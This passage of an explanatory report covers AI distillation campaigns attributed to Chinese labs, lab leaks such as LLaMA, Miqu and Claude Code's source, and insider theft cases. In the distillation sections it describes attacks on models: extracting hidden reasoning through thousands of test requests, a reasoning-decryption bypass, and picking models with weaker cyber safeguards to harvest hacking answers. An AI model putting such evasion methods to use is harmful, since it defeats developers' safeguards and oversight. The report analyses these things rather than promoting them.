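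The government became much more specific on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models that each had allegedly used since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot's list had 18 models, including Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate technique and said they objected to the scale and the targeting.

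According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also challenges the $5.6 million that DeepSeek is supposed to have spent on training, saying it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek got by malicious distillation. The figure leaves out the cost of all data, however DeepSeek acquired it, because it is only the price of 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The models that the advisory says DeepSeek distilled include Grok 4, which came out months after R1, so the list doesn't establish how much of the original R1 came from American models. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs.

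OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. It had stopped a campaign, first seen in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for that link.

China's government has rejected the accusations in public and been somewhat more accommodating in private. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. According to an American official, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July. By the same account, the regulators said they were open to acting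 where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing definite. The advisory says only that the campaigns were "likely" known to the Chinese government. The documents Reuters reviewed are consistent with that caution, since they encourage distillation in general, without instructions to use American models.

Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and that Alibaba did not immediately respond about the September figures. A company has little to gain by answering charges when it hasn't seen the evidence, so their silence is not an admission.

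American companies made the best-organised defence of distillation. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, the letter called distillation an essential technique for improving and evaluating models and asked policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without permission. The signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who distil and Meta distils its own models, but they weren't defending the use of fraudulent accounts. Critics also point out that American labs themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers for training on other people's work.

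### How much of the catching-up it explains

The joint advisory says that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had told senators in April that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main cause.

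Some of this disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. A lab may make distillation the core of its strategy by planning its post-training around Claude's answers, even though most of its model's ability comes from pretraining on its own chips. The published exchange counts and lists of models are also better evidence of how hard a company tried to learn from Claude than of how much it learned. To measure that, someone would have to train the same student model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two.

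Toner also testified before Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported for all three labs in February. Toner might rank distillation higher today, although the people who spoke to Reuters in November, after that figure came out, still called distillation one factor among several.

The timing of China's progress gives some support to the sceptics. SCSP read approximate values off an Epoch AI chart that combines more than 50 tests into one scale. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, and about three points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to the advisory, the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so most of the narrowing seems to have happened before most of the documented distillation. In the ten months after R1's release, while the alleged campaigns continued,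 the gap widened to about nine points.

This evidence is far from conclusive. Chinese labs may have been distilling earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. A later comparison also favours the government's view, since it puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 only five points behind Fable 5, the model the advisory says helped train it. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with real improvements.

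Anthropic argues from the same events that people are wrong to take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that American chip controls don't work, because much of that progress depended on American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. The second point is easier to accept than the first, because a lab that distills another lab's model still needs hardware to train its own.

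### The delay of GLM-5.5

The closest thing to a test of how much distillation matters came in November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. If it matters a great deal, the labs that relied on it should have slowed down.

Safeguards against distillation have apparently slowed two Chinese labs, Z.ai and Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November, says that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

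Washington introduced another measure at almost the same time. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. If a Chinese lab released a model later than planned in the winter of 2026, either measure could be the reason.

The order of events helps a little to separate the effects of the safeguards and the rule. Z.ai first planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then, before it took the rule into account, hoped to finish by the end of the year. Unless Z.ai saw the rule coming, the rule can hardly explain that delay, since the government announced it only three days before it took effect. The rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. So the safeguards may have delayed the release by some weeks, and the rule may delay it by months.

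Even the first delay may have had other causes. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai was already selling, and very large training runs often go wrong. The source said only that safeguards were partly responsible. We can't compare Z.ai with a similar lab that never distilled other labs' models, and the people who described the delay were anonymous.

In the meantime, on 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said that a new design let the model perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. This is Z.ai's own claim, but it suggests that the company could still improve its models without distillation. Kratsios had predicted that developers who depended on distillation would be in trouble once detection improved, but the evidence so far suggests only a delay.

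Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's newest models, which made attractive substitutes, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. According to Anthropic, Z.ai had done something similar earlier in the year. It tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, which Z.ai's staff judged to have weaker safeguards. When only some labs defend their models, a lab that wants to copy them can switch to the next best model available, and it loses only the difference between that model and the one it preferred.

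That difference may be small. Meta released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, and a developer with a model's weights can collect as many answers as it likes without an account. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as authorised distillation where the licence permits it.

### Defences and their cost to ordinary customers

The simplest defence is to find out who is using the model. Anthropic now checks student, security researcher and startup accounts more strictly, and bans accounts it links to a distillation campaign. Distillers are hard to spot because they are rare among customers and a single request from one looks much like a request from anybody else.

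Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be innocent. One reason Toner gives for restraint is that stricter measures against distillation will also catch legitimate activity and make the product harder to buy. A lab can do better by looking for many accounts that act together, since ordinary customers seldom do, and Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts. But Alibaba reportedly moved to a second group of accounts soon after losing the first.

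Labs also hide the model's reasoning, but some of it can still be recovered. OpenAI has hidden reasoning since o1, and Claude now gives a summary of it. Anthropic says one lab made more than 12,000 test requests to extract the hidden reasoning, and that most failed but some worked. The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* describes how a separate group of researchers recovered some of this text and saw signs that Chinese labs might have done so first. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, stressed that there was "no proof".

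Customers with ordinary uses for a model's reasoning lose the most when labs hide it. A programmer whose software agent has made a mistake wants to see where it went wrong, and a summary may leave that out. Outside researchers who look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's reasoning have the same problem.

More drastically, the advisory recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. A follower that trains on slightly wrong answers gets a slightly worse model and may not find out why. The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake will also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. In the example above, that would affect 9,990 customers, some of whom might be writing medical software. Customers banned by mistake at least know about it and can appeal.

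Sharing intelligence burdens customers less. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and the advisory calls for companies that resell API access to take part, as AFCEA reports. Toner prefers this kind of measure because it also helps against hackers and other people who misuse models. It could also reduce switching between teacher models, if Google learns from Anthropic which accounts to watch. But a customer whom one lab wrongly suspects can lose access to other labs' models too.

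A lab can avoid all of these drawbacks by not selling the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But withholding a model means that ordinary customers can't use it and the lab earns much less from its most expensive work. That may be justified for a model that is dangerous enough, but it only keeps the capability from followers until another lab sells a comparable one.

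## Accidental exposure and unauthorised leaks

A model that a lab has not released can still get out through someone's mistake or indiscretion. Here, a leak means information that escapes through an error, or through someone who had access and broke its terms, without being taken by a rival, a state or a criminal. By this definition, the Mercor breach and a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI were not leaks, because hackers were behind both.

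What a follower can do with a leak depends on what got out:

| What escapes | What a follower can do with it | What the follower still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and adapt the model at once | The training data and most of the method |
| Code for a product | Copy how the software around the model works | The model |
| Plans | Prepare before the lab announces anything | An account of how to build it |
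| Technical details in the press | Rule out some designs | Settings, data, code, and certainty that the details are right |

### Meta loses control of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code but sent the weights only to approved applicants. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, academics, people in government or civil society, and researchers at industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta considered each application separately. The licence prohibited commercial use. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) links this caution to Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts that Meta had withdrawn three months earlier after three days of criticism.

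The restrictions lasted a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak and asked websites to take copies down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most people still couldn't easily use it but any malicious actor who looked for it could.

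Within six weeks, people had turned LLaMA from a raw text predictor into several usable chatbots. The fullest timeline comes from a Google engineer's memo, published in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Nine days after the leak, a programmer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for hobbyists. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and another developer published code that could do this training within hours on a single gaming graphics card. By 18 March LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook. At the end of the month a group of universities released Vicuna, trained for $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Berkeley's Koala followed in April, and in more than half of comparisons people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

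Two methods reduced the computing resources this required. With low-rank adaptation, a developer adjusts a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of weights by training two thin grids, 5,000 by 4 and 4 by 5,000, and adding their product to the original. The thin grids hold 40,000 numbers in total, 625 times fewer than the 25 million in the full grid. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes up 26 gigabytes. At four bits it takes up 6.5, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

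The universities might have built their chatbots without the leak, since their researchers were the kind of applicants Meta approved. The leak mainly let everyone else use the results. Developers could share their low-rank adjustments without the original weights, and anyone who had downloaded LLaMA could apply them to their copy. Hobbyists and small developers clearly gained a model they could not have afforded to train. Nobody has shown that a lab near the frontier gained anything, and OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model, less than two weeks after the leak.

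At first, critics could point to only modest harm from the spread of Meta's LLaMA model. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 that Meta should have known the model would spread. They complained that LLaMA would write a letter from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual uses they listed included automated conversations on Tinder. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, but by then Meta had been giving its models away for more than a year.

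Meta's leaders were surprised by how many people wanted the leaked model. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told Goldman that people wrote to say it could create an entire industry. Executives held weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. Some worried that Meta could never charge for something customers were used to getting free, or that it would face lawsuits if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg decided in favour of an open release, and on 18 July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 free for research and for commercial use by all but the largest companies, though it kept the training data secret.

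The leak was only one reason Meta decided to release later Llama models openly. LeCun had favoured open research since he joined the company in 2013, and Meta was behind its rivals and did not depend on selling access to models. But the leak gave supporters of openness evidence of demand that a controlled release would not have produced. Its largest effect on followers may have been to strengthen the case for open release, which let them download each new Llama model with Meta's permission.

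### A customer leaks Mistral's model

The best-known later leak of weights was that of Miqu, a model built on Llama 2 that appeared on 4chan in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had retrained Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

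Mensch called Miqu an old model, but The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had given away, in most early user tests and lost only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. The leak therefore helped people who ran models on their own machines. It would have helped a rival lab less, because the lab could already download Llama 2 and the leaked file did not include Mistral's training data or code.

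Both companies' weights leaked after they gave copies to outsiders. Mistral gave copies to fewer recipients and had watermarked the one that leaked. A watermark can help a company trace a leak to a particular customer, which may deter some people from leaking, but it doesn't stop others from using the file once it is out.

### Claude Code's source

Anthropic's leak of March 2026 involved code instead of weights. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, combines a Claude model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls what it sees and may do. Companies usually scramble such code before release. *Inside Claude Code* explains that on 30 March Anthropic released a version with a source map, a debugging file that lets people recover the original code. Chaofan Shou found the file and posted the code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its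 own AI coding tool's source code*, Anthropic confirmed to Nolan (2026) that some internal code had leaked and blamed human error in packaging the release.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, used the leaked copy to compare Claude Code with ten other agents, mostly coding agents. They found that Claude Code has 43 tools and runs a tool in parallel only if the programmer has marked it as safe to run that way, so it can read several files at once but edits them one at a time. The code also contained dozens of seemingly finished features that Anthropic had not released, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). One would let Claude keep working while the user was idle, and another would have it review past sessions for lessons.

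The leak did not reveal how Anthropic trains Claude, and it did not include the weights or the training data. Paul Price, a security specialist quoted by the blog Live in the Future, called it "more embarrassing than detrimental". However, a list of unreleased features suggests which skills Anthropic wants its next models to have.

Competitors started to resemble Claude Code more closely after the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight systems from April and July 2026. They found that OpenAI's Codex had copied Claude Code's names for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session, and that OpenHands, an open-source agent, had adopted Claude Code's plugin format. But neither change required the leaked code, because outside developers write hooks and plugins for Claude Code, as *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes.

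OpenHands now separates the fixed part of its prompt from the part that changes, so that it can reuse earlier computation. This is a better candidate for a technique that spread through the leak. Barbaste and colleagues trace it to Claude Code too, and customers would not normally see it. But outsiders had reverse-engineered Claude Code before March, so OpenHands could have learned the technique without the leak.

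The harness may also matter less than its size suggests. OpenAI and Mistral develop theirs in public, so a follower could already study the code of good ones. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, reportedly solved at least 74% of the problems on a common programming test, compared with 72.7% reported earlier for Claude Code. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different models, but a follower evidently doesn't need half a million lines of code to get useful work from a strong model. Most of a commercial harness deals with safety, cost and convenience.

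The clearest beneficiary was Claw Code, a rewrite of Claude Code's core that volunteers produced almost immediately. Competitors who train their own models on Claude's outputs may have learned something more useful. Live in the Future reports that the code showed Anthropic adding fake tool definitions to some requests to spoil the data these competitors collect. If that is right, they could now look for the fakes and filter them out.

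### Plans that got out early

Five days before the code leak, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left unpublished material in a data store that anyone could search. Quartz reports that one researcher counted nearly 3,000 files. They included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as larger, more capable and more expensive than its Opus models. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was testing the model, which it called "a step change".

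The draft was an existence proof, and it also suggested that building a larger model still brought large gains. That would have been useful to a rival deciding whether to pay for a bigger training run. But selected customers were already trying Mythos, so the news would probably have reached competitors soon anyway. No rival is known to have changed its plans because of the draft.

The Google memo with the LLaMA timeline was itself leaked. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote it and circulated it inside the company in early April 2023, according to Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*. Someone then shared it on a public Discord server, where SemiAnalysis found it. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce" and argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because volunteers were improving small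 models faster and more cheaply than either company could improve large ones.

The memo may have encouraged followers, but it taught them hardly any technique. Sernau's main technical advice was for Google to pay more attention to low-rank adaptation, which the volunteers were already using. His forecast has held up only in part. Models with public weights have stayed close behind the closed ones, but the strongest have come from well-funded companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, not from one person with a laptop. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it, and so did Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind.

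Sernau's remark about staff is more relevant to whether labs can keep secrets. He wrote that Google was already sharing everything with OpenAI through the senior researchers it was losing, and that until this stopped, "secrecy is a moot point". This is one engineer's opinion, but he wrote it for colleagues who could judge it for themselves, and he apparently didn't expect it to be published.

### GPT-4's design in the press

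OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture out of its March 2023 report, but it stayed secret for only about four months. Patel and Wong (2023) described the design to paying subscribers on 10 July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) noted that the information was on Twitter by the next day. The details largely matched what the programmer George Hotz and others had already said in public.

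GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was a mixture of experts. This design divides much of the network into separate blocks, and the model uses only some of them for each token. GPT-4 reportedly had 16 blocks of about 111 billion parameters each and used two at a time. The numbers are at least consistent, since 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. Two blocks contain about 222 billion parameters, an eighth of the total across all 16, so OpenAI could build a very large model without paying to run all of it for every token.

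A follower could learn from this that the design worked at a scale few others could afford to test. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding the design because other companies could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. Mistral's Mixtral, released that December, also used two experts at a time. But Google had published designs of this type years earlier, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Mistral learned from the press.

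Meta's experience suggests that labs trying to catch up didn't need the information. Meta had read the same reports as everyone else, but its largest Llama 3 model was not a mixture of experts. Goldman writes that by July 2024 the model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks.

### Recall and prevention

Taking down one copy of a leaked file does not affect the others. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, whose users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Anthropic promptly withdrew the faulty version of Claude Code, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. Even if a company removes 99.9% of 40,000 copies, 40 are left, and people can make thousands more from each.

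Takedowns can also affect the wrong people. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, disabled about 8,100 repositories at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic then narrowed the request to just under a hundred, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. By then the developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python. The new version is called Claw Code, and its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. AI has made such rewriting quick enough that a company may have to pursue rewritten versions of its code as well as copies.

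Anthropic had more success containing the leak of its draft announcements because Fortune contacted the company before publishing, which gave it time to close the data store. A lab can contain a leak only if whoever finds it first reports it privately.

Leaked information loses value at different rates. Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206 by July. Barbaste and colleagues found that details such as the number of tools went out of date within weeks, while the basic structure of these systems hardly changed. A follower that studied the leaked code can therefore keep using what it learned about design long after the code is obsolete.

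Anthropic could have prevented both of its leaks with ordinary care. An automatic check can block the release of any package that contains a source map, and a publishing system can keep drafts private by default. Anthropic also had a warning in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source. The security researcher Roy Paz thought somebody had skipped the normal safeguards in 2026, which Anthropic denied to Nolan. If nobody skipped them, the safeguards still could not catch the problem a year after the first leak.

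Meta and Mistral could have kept their weights private by letting outsiders use the models only on the companies' own machines. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered this. Restricting access this way would have made some research harder, because studying or modifying a model's internals requires much more access than a chat window gives.

Software checks do little to stop an employee who decides to share a memo or talk to a journalist. A lab can show its plans to fewer people, but Sernau needed colleagues across Google to read his memo because he wrote it to persuade them that the company was making a mistake.

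## Theft by insiders and by intruders

Theft here means taking know-how deliberately and without permission, whether the thief works at the lab or breaks in from outside. Some thieves act for themselves or an employer, and others act for a government. An employee who takes a lab's documents may want them for a new job or a new company. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied about 14,000 pages of company files into a personal account while he was looking for work in China. Half of the charges against him depended on whether he had acted for a government.

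### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software behind its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him legitimate access to the documents he later took. They described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the systems it builds around other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The documents covered the infrastructure for training models, not training methods or weights.

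Ding copied text and screenshots from internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. The Wire China, a news site, reports that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 in the first three months. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, and prosecutors called 105 of them trade secrets. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so if each of Ding's documents counted as one upload, they made up about one in 1.7 million over the year.

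In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing startup, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800. That August its chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal document library. Ding said he preferred to wait until he was back in China, adding that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job. American courts draw a similar line, in that they don't treat an employee's general skill as a trade secret. But Ding still worked at Google, and he already had hundreds of its documents in his own account.

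Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for running large clusters of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that trains and funds startups. Prosecutors said he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to write his own reference, and downloaded a voice changer the day before a scheduled phone call about it. MiraclePlus accepted him and agreed to invest in return for 7% of Zhisuan. In his slides for its investor day in Beijing that November, Ding proposed to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

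### How Google found out

In early December 2023, three weeks before Google caught Ding, its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without discovering the 1,255 documents.

Ding took that call in China, where it was one in the morning. He had lent his badge to an intern, who scanned it at his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December. Google has a system that is supposed to raise an alarm when an employee's badge and laptop are in different places, but The Wire China reports that Google missed the mismatch.

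Late in December, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access, searched records of his past activity and found the uploads. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Ding had deleted the PDFs from his work laptop, but the FBI found copies in his personal account.

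### Whether anyone used the documents

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them, according to The Wire China. He did download them to his own computer in December 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, but the FBI took his devices within weeks.

Ding came closest to a disclosure when he submitted a product video with his MiraclePlus application. Prosecutors said it showed him explaining technology that Google had built, and a MiraclePlus executive watched it. Such a video could persuade an investor that the technology worked, but an engineer would need far more information to rebuild it.

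His fundraising also suggests that he made little use of the files. In April 2023, after he had uploaded most of them, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned Rongshu down, partly because the pitch lacked technical detail. Ding had thousands of pages of such detail, so either he was careful not to show it or he had not worked out how to turn it into a plan.

Another company might not have found the documents easy to use either. Steve Novak, an expert witness for Ding's defence, testified that it was very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Before the thefts became known, a recruiter had made a similar point, passing on one Chinese company's worry that Google's systems were so specialised that Google engineers might struggle elsewhere. Toner also notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to an advanced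 chip factory, and nearly all of those belong to TSMC.

The documents about running other companies' chips were probably the most useful to a follower. Rongshu had planned to buy Nvidia chips, as many developers do, and software for coordinating thousands of them would help anyone who owned that many. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time, so it could hardly have built such a system alone, but it was looking for partners that could help. Its list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company. Ding said that Lingang Group, another state-owned company, was willing to invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and provide computing power if the founder of MiraclePlus took part.

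### Why the espionage convictions did not last

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld the seven theft counts.

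For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters. They did not have to prove that the government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had already settled that point when he refused to dismiss the charges.

The dates did not support the prosecutors' case. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter. He cited national AI policy in a presentation in November 2023. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and an internal Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as possible customers. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.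 Prosecutors replied that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria objected that they had not told the jury the download was theft.

Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). By late 2023 Ding had merely decided to "make money off the Chinese government". But on the theft counts, Chhabria called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

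Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding was appealing against his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

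That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's investment vehicles. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The government accuses all five of taking part in the theft or supporting it. At Ding's trial, though, prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus as another victim of his lies.

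Ding's intentions mattered in court, but they matter less to a lab that wants to keep its know-how from a rival state, because a thief who wants only to get rich can still sell to a government. If Zhisuan had built a computing platform for Sugon, a Chinese state company would have benefited from Google's work without anyone recruiting a spy.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI says that one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, took its source code for a new job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses Li of breach of contract, trade secret theft, unlawful access to data and fraud. Source code could be more immediately useful to a rival AI lab than Ding's notes on data centres, because engineers can run it or search it for particular settings.

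Li left xAI suddenly, three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, according to the account of the complaint in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports xAI's allegations that Li renamed and compressed files before uploading them to a personal system, then deleted his browser history and system logs. By 11 August xAI had discovered enough to send him a demand letter. Over two days of meetings that week, with his criminal lawyer present, Li allegedly admitted the theft in a handwritten document. He had also allegedly changed the passwords to important accounts and said he could not remember the new ones, which would have made it harder for xAI to check whether he had passed the files on.

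The case against Li appears to be unresolved. In September 2025 his lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that obeying parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li also faced a criminal investigation. In mid-June 2026 Bloomberg Law still described his admission as xAI's allegation and mentioned no judgment against him.

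xAI's separate suit against OpenAI is over. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed it in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, she thought xAI might have a case against a couple of the employees. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, did not get them, and filed a new version in March.

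The amended complaint relied on how OpenAI had recruited Li, including that it had asked him about past projects and considered where he would fit best. On 15 June Lin called these routine parts of hiring and held that asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Otherwise, she reasoned, almost any employer who asked about a candidate's experience could face a lawsuit. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) notes that xAI may not amend the complaint again.

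Lin's decision makes it harder for a lab to stop its employees from sharing know-how in job interviews elsewhere. An interviewer can ask about a past project without asking for a secret, and the lab will rarely know what the candidate said.

The decision does not establish what, if anything, Li told OpenAI, because Lin was judging only whether xAI's allegations were enough for the case to continue. The case ended before a trial could test them. Even at trial, xAI would have had trouble proving that OpenAI used its methods. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* draws on an older case about the source code of self-driving cars, in which a former chief executive allegedly copied the code and founded a competitor. Experts in such a dispute can compare the two programs line by line. But a lab that uses a stolen training recipe ends up with a file of weights, and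 nobody can tell from the numbers which recipe produced them.

Apple and OpenAI are also accusing each other of theft, but their dispute is mainly about devices. Apple sued in July 2026, claiming that former employees had emailed themselves internal information before leaving for OpenAI. In November OpenAI countersued over a former employee who allegedly copied dozens of documents about its unreleased devices and product plans. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports OpenAI's further claim that this person presented the plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request. Apple denies the counterclaims. If OpenAI is right, the recipient learned the secrets directly, which nobody has shown in the Ding or Li cases, although Apple could not learn how to train a frontier model from device plans.

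### The break-in at OpenAI

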